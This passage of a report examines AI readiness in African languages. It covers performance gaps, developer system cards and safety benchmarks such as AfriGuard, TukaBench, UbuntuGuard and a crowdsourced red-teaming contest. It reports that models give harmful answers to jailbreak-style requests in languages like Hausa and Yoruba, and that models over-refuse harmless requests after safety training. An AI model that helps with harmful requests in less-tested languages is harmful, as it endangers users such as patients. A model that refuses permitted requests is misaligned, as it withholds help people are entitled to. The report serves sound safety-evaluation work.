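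Ugandan farmers already use Sunflower, and one of them could act on a bad forecast before safety testing is possible in Luganda.

### The policy criterion

Azime and colleagues treat a national AI policy as a sign that a government might regulate AI, invest in local skills and monitor deployment. There is a reasonable case for this criterion, because a benchmark is more useful if a regulator will act on the results. But as they apply it, it does little to distinguish between languages, and the data behind it are out of date.

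Of the 57 African languages in FLORES-200, 41 have speakers in at least one country with a policy. Only 24 of the 57 are in the top two categories, so at least 17 of the 41 are emerging languages.

A language qualifies through a single country, however few people there speak it. Swahili presumably qualifies through Rwanda, where it is an official language, because the count does not include Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda or the Democratic Republic of Congo. Rwanda's policy does not protect Swahili speakers in Kenya.

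The count of 12 countries comes from a 2025 report by the Kenyan organisation Lawyers Hub. By April 2026 the OECD's list had 17, including six that the older count leaves out (Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Mauritania and Zimbabwe). The OECD's list omits South Africa, which the older count includes and which has since published a draft policy and withdrawn it.

If the count were updated, Kikuyu and Kamba, whose speakers live almost entirely in Kenya, would meet the criterion, as would Dyula, which is spoken in Côte d'Ivoire. Northern Sotho and Afrikaans would probably fail it, since most of their speakers live in South Africa. The update would not change the amount of text in these languages or the quality of the models.

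Even a correct count would be weak evidence of oversight, since none of the OECD's examples of government action on AI is a test of a model. AI4D's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* lists fragile institutions and limited infrastructure among the reasons AI risks are especially acute in Africa. Most of the native speakers and local technologists who answered the readiness team's questionnaire were unsure or unaware of their country's AI strategy, investments or rules.

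Language policy might be a better criterion than a national AI strategy, because schools, courts and broadcasters produce text every day in the languages they use. *Where Are We?* (2025), which introduced Sahara, a broad benchmark of African languages, links differences in model performance to policies that left some languages with much less data than others.

One could also argue that, if the purpose is to protect people, languages whose speakers live under no AI policy need outside safety tests more, because nobody in their own countries is likely to run them. Azime and colleagues were looking for languages in which a benchmark is feasible now, which is a sensible way to start. A funder who used their list to decide where tests are most needed would be misreading it.

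### How far behind English?

The readiness report compares African languages with those of other regions using results from mSTEB, an earlier benchmark that covers four text tasks. African languages had the lowest regional average on every task for all three models compared. In reading comprehension, for example, GPT-4o averaged 77.0% in African languages, 84.7% in South Asian languages and 87.2% in those of western, northern and southern Europe.

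A more detailed comparison comes from *AfroBench* (2023), by Jessica Ojo and colleagues, which has grown since its first version and now gathers 22 datasets in 64 African languages. AfroBench-Lite, a smaller version that is cheaper to run, has seven tasks in 14 languages. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, had the best African average of the models in the readiness report:

| Task | English | Average of 14 African languages | Gap |
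|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 3.4 |
| Sorting texts by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 4.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 9.1 |
| Knowledge questions | 71.4 | 60.2 | 11.2 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 | 21.0 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 22.5 |
| Translation | 73.1 | 47.3 | 25.8 |
| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

The 14-point gap is an average, and it varies widely by task. GPT-4.1 was almost as good at sorting texts in African languages as in English, but much worse at reasoning and writing. The design of a health tool therefore matters a lot. A system that reads a message in Hausa and decides whether a nurse should see it is doing something close to sorting, while a chatbot that works out a dose and explains it in Hausa has to reason and write.

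The 14 languages also rate higher overall than the 58 languages ranked in the readiness report. Nine of the 14 are fully ready and only three are emerging (Lingala, Luganda and Wolof), whereas 15 of the 58 are fully ready and 33 are emerging. An average over all 58 would very likely be lower than 67.0.

Some of the English scores look wrong. Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, got 93.7% on English reading comprehension, while GPT-4.1 got 73.9% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.0%. Meta's Llama 4 got 11.2% on English knowledge questions with four possible answers, where random guessing would get about 25%. The most likely explanation is that the scoring software marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. If this lowered GPT-4.1's scores more in English than in African languages, the true gap is larger than 14 points, and if it lowered them more in African languages, the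 gap is smaller.

Open-weight models were further behind. On IrokoBench, a human-translated benchmark in 17 African languages, the best open model, Gemma 2 27B, reached only 63% of GPT-4o's performance. On AfroBench-Lite, its successor, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 52.6 in African languages, compared with 43.5 for Gemma 2 27B, which closed a good part of the gap to GPT-4.1. Lugha-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model adapted to African languages, averaged only 21.0, but it also did badly in English (31.3), so the test may not suit it. On the full AfroBench, all the general-purpose models did worse than much smaller models trained for a single task.

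A model can also reply in the wrong language. The readiness team prompted GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, in African languages and used language-identification software to check whether it replied in the same language. It usually did in Swahili, but it often refused or switched to English in Fon, Sotho, Swati, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara. Northern and Southern Sotho are both rated fully ready, the best category, even though GPT-4o often failed to reply in Sotho. Some of these failures may be identification errors, since the software could easily mistake one Sotho language for the other.

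### Text and performance

Azime and colleagues suspected that models do worse in African languages partly because they have seen less text in them. To check, they compared the amount of text in FineWeb2 with GPT-4o's scores in the 14 AfroBench-Lite languages, both relative to English. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree. You rank the languages by amount of text, rank them again by score, and take the difference d between the two ranks for each language. For n languages without ties, the correlation is:

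ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. The team got 0.85 for topic classification and 0.64 for translation. With 14 languages, this means that a language's rank by score typically differed from its rank by text by about two places for topic classification and between three and four for translation.

Swahili has the most text of the 14 languages and the best scores. Zulu and Hausa are in the middle on both, and Wolof is near the bottom. Google Translate and Meta's translation model NLLB also tend to score higher on languages with more text.

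Fourteen is a small sample, and the team asks readers to treat the figures with caution. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.95 for topic classification and 0.13 to 0.88 for translation. The relationship is probably real in both cases, but it could be quite weak for translation. The intervals overlap too much to conclude that text matters more for classification than for translation.

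The correlation also doesn't show that more text causes better performance. A language with a lot of text usually has more speakers, more newspapers and more linguists, who may also have produced better test questions. Amharic shows that other things matter too. Gemini 2.0 sorted Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones but translated into Amharic much less well. Azime and colleagues suspect the way models split the Amharic script into tokens.

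A ministry without test results can use the amount of text in a language to make a fair first guess about how well a model will do. The guess is least useful for mid-ranked languages, where a difference of three or four places could separate a usable tool from a bad one.

### What developers report

All of these scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier. McGill NLP's AfroBench project page, *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, still lists GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the leaders, and Azime and colleagues were using GPT-4.1 in October 2026. In *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* (April 2026), Chair argued that systems that do well in English still often perform significantly worse in African languages, sometimes by enough to raise questions about safety. For scores on current models, one has to look at what the companies publish.

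The companies publish most of their test results in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results on Global MMLU, a set of knowledge questions in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa (also called Nyanja). Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0%, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 89.0%. GPT-4.1 scored 60.2% on knowledge questions in AfroBench-Lite's African languages, so models have probably improved a lot since 2025, although the two tests cover different languages.

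An average over 42 languages can still hide a serious gap. Suppose Fable 5.1 got 80% in Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa and averaged 95.1% in the other 39. The overall average would still be 94.0%, although the gap would be slightly larger than GPT-4.1's 14 points. If the three languages were at 40%, the others would have to average more than 98%, which is hard to believe. The average therefore rules out a collapse in African languages but not a gap that would matter in a clinic. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that Claude's output quality varies by language.

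The safety tests cover far fewer languages. Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It used the same languages for the harmless requests that measure over-refusal. Arabic, English and French have many millions of speakers in Africa, so the tests are relevant there. But Anthropic doesn't specify which variety of Arabic it used, and the list has no indigenous language from south of the Sahara, such as Hausa.

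The results also depend on how people reach the model. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.53% of the harmful requests on Anthropic's own website, where the company adds safety instructions to every conversation, and to 94.67% through the programming interface without added instructions. Anthropic grades this test strictly and runs it without some of its production safeguards, so real users should see fewer bad answers. The lower figure is still more relevant to Rwandan government developers who build on Claude, because they have to write their own instructions. Both figures are averages over the seven languages, which don't include Kinyarwanda.

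OpenAI used to publish more about African languages. Its 2024 system card for GPT-4o reported results in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. Outside researchers and language facilitators helped develop the tests, and OpenAI released the translated questions along with a new reading test called Uhura Eval. On one of the tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English but 6.1% in Amharic, and GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English and 42.7% in Amharic. The tests measured comprehension and reasoning, but they gave a separate score for each language, so a developer could see that GPT-4o mini was a poor choice for Amharic.

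OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is much longer, but none of its first nine chapters is about languages. OpenAI based many of the safety tests on difficult conversations from real use, so some prompts may well be in Swahili or Hausa, but the card doesn't name any test language in its account of harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and health. Health questions matter most for Horizon1000. On HealthBench Professional, a test with clinicians' questions, the model scored 64.7 out of 100 after an adjustment for answer length, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI doesn't break the score down by language. OpenAI has published its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, in Swahili and Somali, so it does want African readers.

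Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, each with its own card. Anthropic said its September tests used largely the same methods as those for its previous model, so the list of languages it tests for safety may well have stayed the same.

Anthropic could report ability in more detail with almost no extra work, because it must already have the 42 separate Global MMLU scores that it averaged. Safety results in Kinyarwanda would take new work, and native speakers would have to write prompts and check the grading. Rwanda has agreements with both companies and could ask them for these results.

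## AfriGuard and other safety tests in African languages

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes safety scores for Hausa, Swahili or Kinyarwanda, so the evidence on how models handle harmful requests in these languages comes from outside researchers, most of whom published in 2026. The most detailed test, *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026), found that the best commercial model it graded was almost as safe in ten African languages as in English. Smaller models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers made no sense. Azime and Alabi also led the readiness report on African languages.

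### Building AfriGuard

The ten languages are Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Every prompt also exists in English, so comparing a model's answers to the same request in English and in one of these languages can show how much the language matters.

Azime and colleagues first drew up ten categories of harm, starting from JailbreakBench, an English safety benchmark, and the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. They then added ideas from *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* and from the policy institute Research ICT Africa, and consulted two experts on AI governance in Africa. Most of the categories, such as violence, privacy and hate speech, would be familiar to any company. One, "ethical and moral risk", comes only from the African agenda and covers manipulation and deception that may be legal.

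xAI's Grok 3 then wrote about 500 scenarios in English for each language, set in countries where people speak that language. The team chose Grok because other models had too little information about current events in those countries or refused to write about sensitive topics. For each scenario, Grok wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts. In one Swahili example, fraudsters pose as aid agencies for refugees in Goma, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. One safe prompt is a question about how to register a charity there, and one unsafe prompt is a request for a fraudulent fundraising email.

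Three native speakers checked whether each scenario was plausible and true to local life. Three native speakers also labelled each English prompt as safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. They chose the harm category by majority vote too, with a language coordinator as a fourth voter. Google Translate then produced the African-language versions, and annotators corrected them. Half of the prompts, 9,940 in all, form the test set, and their scenarios do not appear in the training data.

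### Sorting safe prompts from unsafe ones

In the first test, models labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe, which is the job of a guardrail model. Azime and colleagues report the results as F1 scores. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the model flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

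Suppose that 500 of 1,000 prompts are unsafe, and a guardrail flags 300 prompts, 250 of them correctly. For unsafe prompts, its precision is 83%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 62.5%. Its F1 for safe prompts is 75%. AfriGuard's scores are weighted averages of the two F1 scores, which here would be about 69%. Tossing a coin would score about 50%, and flagging every prompt would score 33%.

In African languages, nearly half of the guardrail models scored 53.1% or less, about the same as random guessing or worse. Meta's Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly let harmful prompts through, while most of the others flagged harmless ones. A Kenyan bank that used a guardrail from the first group would miss scams, while one from the second would annoy its customers by flagging harmless messages.

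These scores may somewhat understate how well the guardrails work. The team tested them with the same kind of general instructions as the other models, but a guardrail is usually designed for its own format and list of harms. A bank would still have reason to consider a general-purpose model instead, because those did much better. The best open-weight model, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, which researchers had adapted to African languages, scored 90.6%.

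Models did worse when they had to name the harm category, and none reached 60%. In African languages, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Uganda's Sunflower all scored about 54% or 55%. No model scored above 17% on ethical and moral risk or above 33% on systemic risks, such as infrastructure sabotage.

The low scores are less alarming than they look. There are ten categories, so guessing would score about 10%, and many requests fit more than one. The fraudulent email, for example, is both a crime and a deception. Harmless prompts also have a category, which apparently counts towards the score. The question about registering a charity in Goma is labelled "criminal activity and exploitation" because that was the topic of its scenario, so a model that correctly found nothing criminal in it would be marked wrong. For most purposes, the safe or unsafe label matters far more than the category.

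### Graded answers

Recognising a harmful prompt is different from answering it well, so the team also collected models' own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, acted as the LLM judge and graded 2,500 answers per model on safety, cultural understanding and language quality. It gave each a grade of 1, 3, 5 or 7, which the team converted to a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for six of the ten models:

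| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English | Average of all three grades, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 | 62.4 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 |
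| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 | 24.5 |

AfriqueQwen was excellent at spotting unsafe prompts but scored only 55.1 for the safety of its own answers. A developer could reasonably use it to filter prompts for another model, but using it as a chatbot would require much more care.

OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B had the lowest language score, 6.4. The second-lowest grade is worth 33 points, so at least 80% of its answers must have got the lowest grade. Under the judge's instructions, that grade is only for answers that are empty, incomprehensible, largely in the wrong language or otherwise useless. A technical fault may explain part of this, since the model writes good English but scored only 53.7 for it. Some of its answers were probably blank or cut off.

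### Incidental non-assistance

A model sometimes fails to help with a harmful request only because its answer is incoherent, off-topic, incomplete or in the wrong language. This isn't a refusal, because there is no sign that the model recognised the harm. Azime and colleagues call it incidental non-assistance and found it often in African languages.

Suppose a model gets 100 unsafe prompts in Hausa and gives 40 harmful answers, 30 real refusals and 30 garbled replies. A test that counts only harmful answers would score the model as safe 60% of the time, although it refused only 30% of the requests.

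*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked three native speakers per language to label each of five models' answers to 50 harmful prompts as "refused", "harmful" or "deflected", which meant that the answer neither refused nor did what the user asked. Across six languages, 34.9% of answers were refusals, 32.7% were harmful and 32.3% were deflections.

| Language | Refused | Harmful | Deflected | Apparent safety if only harmful answers count |
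|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 70.8% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 52.4% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 58.4% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 65.6% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 78.0% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 78.4% |

Amharic looks like the safest of the six languages on the usual measure, yet it has the fewest refusals. Swahili has four times as many refusals but looks less safe.

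The opposite measure, which counts only refusals, can mislead too. *LSR* (2026) reports that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to 35–55% in four West African languages. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, point out that this test covered a single model, used software to detect refusals and did not check whether the model had understood the prompts. When the model didn't refuse, it presumably gave harmful answers to some prompts and nonsense to others, but the refusal rates don't separate the two.

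Automated judges can also count nonsense as refusal, because a judge that can choose only between safe and unsafe has to label nonsense safe. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, 2026) gave 500 harmful prompts in Hausa to Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, and had Gemini label each answer as safe or unsafe. The model's refusal rate was 100%, but Gemini also rated 96.2% of these "refusals" as low in quality, and the model often hadn't engaged with the prompt at all.

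### What happens as models become more fluent

A model that is safe only because it doesn't understand Hausa may become less safe as its Hausa improves. In the example above, the model understood 70 prompts and refused 30 of them, or 43%. If its next version understands all 100 and still refuses 43%, it will give 57 harmful answers, up from 40. Its apparent safety score will fall from 60% to 43%, although nobody has weakened its safety training.

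This seems to have happened with Grok in Amharic. On harmful prompts set in African contexts, Akinode and colleagues found that deflections fell from 50.2% with Grok 3 to 27.4% with the newer Grok 4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4% and refusals rose from 36.7% to 54.2%. Among responses that weren't deflections, the harmful share barely changed, from 26% to 25%. These figures are rough because they come from an LLM judge that agreed with people least in Amharic.

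A similar pattern appears in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), which tested four small models in English and in four lower-resource languages. Overall, harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the other languages, but the drop occurred only on requests that the models did not understand. On requests that they understood, the harmful share hardly changed (67.9% and 71.0%, excluding copyright requests).

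Models can become more dangerous as they gain fluency in a language if they don't also learn to refuse harmful requests in it, but developers usually improve safety at the same time. In tests by Akinode and colleagues, harmful answers in African languages fell from 23.5% with GPT-4o to 9.3% with GPT-5.2, and deflections fell from 15.8% to 7.6%.

GPT-4o mini appears to be such a case in Yoruba. Anyanwu and colleagues gave six models 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and native speakers graded a sample of 120 answers per model and language. These are the results in Yoruba:

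| Model | Prompts understood | Refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 0% | 11% |
| Aya 101 | 28% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 1% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 55% | 6% |

Models that understand the prompts better give more harmful responses, except in the last row, where Gemini 2.0 Flash both understands the prompts and refuses them. GPT-4o mini refused 47% of the same prompts in English, so it had learned to refuse, but it almost never did so in Yoruba. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, and all of them are old.

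The comprehension figures also need care. GPT-4o mini is reported to have understood only 50% of the English prompts, which can't be right. The graders probably saw no sign of understanding in short refusals like "I can't help with that", so a model that refuses briefly gets a low comprehension score.

Developers who adapt open-weight models to African languages run the greatest risk of producing a fluent model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The original safety training was mostly in English, so each time these developers improve a model's Luganda or Hausa, they would need to count refusals, harmful answers and garbled replies again.

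### Who wrote the questions and who graded the answers

The AfriGuard team told Grok to write "benign" prompts and "highly dangerous or illegal" ones, so AfriGuard has few requests in between, such as a herbalist's question about how much of a toxic plant is safe to use. This probably explains why the annotators agreed so closely. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, their average for the safe and unsafe labels was 0.985, and for Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu it was exactly 1. These figures were also measured after the team had asked groups with low agreement to review their labels. Real users will send many more doubtful cases, and models will presumably make more mistakes on them.

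The scenarios seem to be mostly accurate. Annotators rated at least 98% of them as plausible for every language except Wolof, where the figure was 84.8%. The bar was fairly low, since a rating of 3 out of 5 counted as good. Wolof is the only one of the ten languages that represents a mainly French-speaking setting, so Grok may be less accurate about Senegal, or the Wolof annotators may have been stricter.

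Safety tests benefit from local scenarios. Akinode and colleagues compared translations of standard Western prompts with versions adapted to African settings. On average across English and seven African languages, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2.6% of the standard prompts and 10.9% of the adapted ones. In English alone, the rate rose from 1% to 7%, so language explains only part of the difference. The adapted prompts name real places and institutions and are not exact equivalents of the originals, so they may also be harder to recognise as harmful.

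Correcting the translations can't fully make up for writing in English first. A corrected translation is good, standard Swahili, but mothers who text a Kenyan health service in Sheng write quite differently, as do people who leave out the tone marks in Yoruba. The method did spare annotators from inventing hundreds of harmful requests, which was one of the team's reasons for using a model.

The choice of judge raises a different problem. Azime and colleagues tried three models as judges, and two of them often refused or failed to grade answers to unsafe prompts. In African languages, this happened in 71% of cases with Claude Fable 5 and 36% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 5% for Gemini in English. The team chose GPT-5.6 Sol because it failed in only 0.1% of cases, but it comes from the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna, the top scorer.

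A model used as a judge may favor answers that resemble its own. In the Nairobi clinics, GPT-4.1's ratings showed a larger benefit from GPT-4o's advice than the doctors' ratings did. Reviewers who checked a sample of Sol's labels agreed with at least 87% of them, but the team doesn't break this down by model, so the figure doesn't rule out that Sol graded Luna more leniently. A modest bias could account for some of Luna's 16-point lead over Gemini 3.6 Flash. Bias is much less likely to explain the 68-point gap between Luna and Llama 3.1 8B. Native speakers could test for bias by grading a few hundred answers from Luna and Gemini without knowing which model wrote them.

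The judge's instructions on culture also include a question left over from an earlier version, "Would a Nigerian respond this way?", although only three of the ten languages are mainly Nigerian. Sol received the country's name with each prompt, so this may have had little effect. Still, the cultural scores for Amharic and Zulu deserve less trust than the others.

### Small models trained on AfriGuard

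Azime and colleagues trained their own guardrails on the training half of AfriGuard, plus extra English prompts about 40 countries. They started with AfroXLMR, a language model with 270 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the size of Google's guardrail ShieldGemma 9B. The trained model was competitive with ShieldGemma both at labelling prompts and at naming categories. A model that small can run on cheap hardware, so a clinic or start-up could keep it on its own computer instead of sending patients' messages abroad.

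The result probably overstates how well the small guardrails would do in practice. Their test prompts had new scenarios, but Grok wrote them from the same instructions as the training prompts. In the Swahili example, the safe prompt is a short question and the unsafe one is a long, detailed command. If that pattern is common, a small model could score well by learning that commands are unsafe. Testing it on a few hundred real user messages would show whether it had learned more than that.

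The team also trained a detector to tell refusals from other answers. It scored above 90% in both English and African languages, compared with under 70% for an existing detector. However, the detector receives the prompt as well as the answer, and in AfriGuard every unsafe prompt comes with a refusal and every safe prompt with a helpful answer. It could therefore score well by recognising unsafe prompts, without using the answer. In real use, it might label a harmful answer as a refusal, which is the worst mistake it could make. To rule this out, the team would have to test it on unsafe prompts with harmful answers.

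Training chatbots on the data also improved some scores but lowered others. Ordinary training on AfriGuard's prompts and answers raised AfriqueQwen3.5 4B's safety score in African languages from 50.5 to 73.9 and its language quality score from 39.4 to 55.0. Its cultural score fell from 58.2 to 47.8, perhaps because it had learned to imitate Grok's translated answers. When the team instead trained it to name the risk before answering, its safety score fell to 38.5.

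Lemofouet and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Hausa. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples, 3,000 corrected by people and the rest raw machine translations. This raised the share of its refusals that were of medium or high quality from about 4% to 45%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 9.6% to 24.5%. A second stage of training, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, cut over-refusal to 11% but made nearly all the refusals unreadable again. The raw translations helped in the first stage, as the model refused 40.5% of harmless requests when trained on only the 3,000 corrected examples.

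### UbuntuGuard

AfriGuard has one set of harm categories for all countries. UbuntuGuard, from January 2026, tests whether a guardrail can apply rules supplied with the conversation. For example, a health ministry might want a guardrail to enforce its own rule that a chatbot must always send pregnant women with a fever to a clinic.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is based on questions that Google had collected for another project from 155 experts, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. In one question, a Nigerian expert describes young smokers' belief that their age protects them. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for a chatbot. Two other models then wrote conversations in which the chatbot either followed all the rules or broke at least one.

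The paper calls these rules "policies", but no government or regulator wrote them. GPT-5 generated them to describe good conduct in, for example, a Nigerian conversation about smoking. The questions are local, but how well the rules fit local conditions depends on GPT-5. The format would work just as well with official rules, such as a country's malaria guidelines.

Abdullahi and colleagues tested 15 models in three settings, and six of them appear here:

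| Model | Rules and conversation in English | Rules in English, conversation in an African language | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B (guardrail) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| PolyGuard 7B (guardrail) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (guardrail) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (guardrail) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
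| DeepSeek 3.1 (general) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

These F1 scores are not comparable with AfriGuard's. A score as low as 1.4 almost certainly means that the team calculated F1 only for the rule-breaking class. Roughly half of the conversations break a rule, so a guardrail that flagged everything would score about 67. PolyGuard's 60.9 is worse than that, although it looks better than the 53.1% that amounts to chance in AfriGuard.

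Eleven of the 15 models did better when the rules stayed in English and only the conversation was in an African language. A developer in Accra building a Twi chatbot should probably start with English rules. As in AfriGuard, large general-purpose models beat most of the specialised guardrails.

The weakest part of UbuntuGuard is its translation. Google Translate produced all the African-language versions, and a GPT-based tool scored their quality. Volunteers for Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, one per language, each checked 20 pairs of rules and conversations, or 80 of the 3,572 in total. The team used their judgments to set a 70% pass mark for all the languages. This cut the Igbo test set from 388 pairs to 98, left 39 in Nyanja and removed Tumbuka completely.

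The tool scored the Ewe translations of the rules 95.3 on average, slightly higher than Swahili's 93.3. This is hard to believe, because Swahili has far more text online. The tool may miss mistakes in Ewe, and no Ewe speaker took part in the check. Ewe also had the highest error rate (41%) when the rules were in English. Either the models are bad at Ewe or many of the Ewe conversations don't mean what they should, and a developer in Ghana or Togo can't tell which from the scores.

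### The GSMA–Zindi benchmark

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, instead asked the public to find prompts that made models give harmful answers. It ran the contest in March and April 2026 with Zindi, an African platform for data-science competitions, and offered $5,000 in prizes. The targets were models trained in Africa or already in use there, according to Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026). The resulting benchmark came out on 29 July.

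The 320 participants submitted 42,329 prompts, of which 4,216, about one in ten, were kept. *Final Scores Are Live 🙌 Congrats to the winners!* (meganomaly, 2026), a post by the organisers, explains the selection. Software first removed incomplete entries and near-duplicates. Several LLM judges then scored each entry on 20 points, such as whether the model's answer was harmful and whether the participant had classified it correctly. Finally, the organisers reran the prompts and kept only those that reliably produced the harmful behaviour.

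According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, eight languages make up 95% of the tests. Swahili accounts for a third, Hausa for just over a fifth, Yoruba for 14.1% and Igbo for 9.3%, while Zulu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan have between 3% and 7% each. The organisers count 18 African languages plus mixtures, though some press accounts mention only these eight. The other ten languages and the mixtures therefore share the remaining 5%, or about 210 tests. Harmful instructions are the largest category, at 14.5% of tests. Unsafe medical advice accounts for 7.7%, or about 325 tests across all languages.

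The LLM judges are a concern here too. Two of the three came from the Aya and Qwen families, and older or smaller models from both did badly elsewhere. Aya 101 understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts from Anyanwu and colleagues, and Qwen2.5-7B produced mostly nonsense in Hausa. The organisers don't give the size of the models they used, and larger ones may be much better. Participants also had to supply an English version of each prompt, which would have helped the judges. Claude Sonnet decided when the judges disagreed.

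Every test in the set has already made at least one model fail. The set is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but a model's failure rate on it would not estimate how often that model fails with ordinary users. The organisers also removed broken answers. This keeps nonsense from counting as harm, but it leaves out cases where a model failed to help with a harmful request only because its Yoruba was poor. The same model might give harmful help when its Yoruba improves.

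No model has a published score on the benchmark, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. A phone company adding a chatbot to its customer app could run the tests itself, but it would have to use native speakers to grade the answers or accept the risks of an LLM judge.

### Missing languages and wrong answers

| Test | African languages | Size | Source of the prompts | Published model scores |
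|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriGuard | 10 | About 2,000 prompts per language | Grok 3, with checks by native speakers | Yes |
| TukaBench | 7 | 986 prompts per language | Translated benchmark and new prompts by people in Nigeria | Yes |
| UbuntuGuard | 10 | 2,307 test conversations | Experts' questions, expanded by models | Yes |
| GSMA–Zindi | 18 | 4,216 prompts | Competition participants | No |

AfriGuard, TukaBench and UbuntuGuard do not include Kinyarwanda, and it is not one of the eight main languages in the GSMA–Zindi set. Yet Horizon1000 is starting in Rwanda's clinics. AfriGuard's method needed three annotators and a coordinator per language, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a Kinyarwanda safety test for a programme worth up to $50 million.

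The tests also provide little evidence about answers that are fluent, well meant and wrong. If a nurse in Kano asks in Hausa for a malaria dose and gets the wrong number in perfect Hausa, the answer is neither a refusal nor nonsense, and AfriGuard's judge has no treatment guideline to compare it with. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) did compare answers with national guidelines. A frontier model gave sound clinical answers in Hausa to every type of question, including emergencies, but the smaller models that poorer clinics can afford to run did not. A health ministry that plans to install a small model on a clinic's own computer therefore can't rely on a frontier model's results, even in the right language.

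## Kenya's part in joint government testing

Kenya is the only African member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union work out how to test AI models. In two of the Network's joint exercises, Kenyan annotators graded how models behaved in Kiswahili (Swahili), the only African language in either. In the first, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the prompts designed to trick it. In the second, models that could act on a user's behalf handled only about a third of their Kiswahili tasks safely.

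### How Kenya joined and who does the work

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and took its present name in late 2025. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports that Kenya was a founding member, represented by Philip Thigo, its special envoy on technology.

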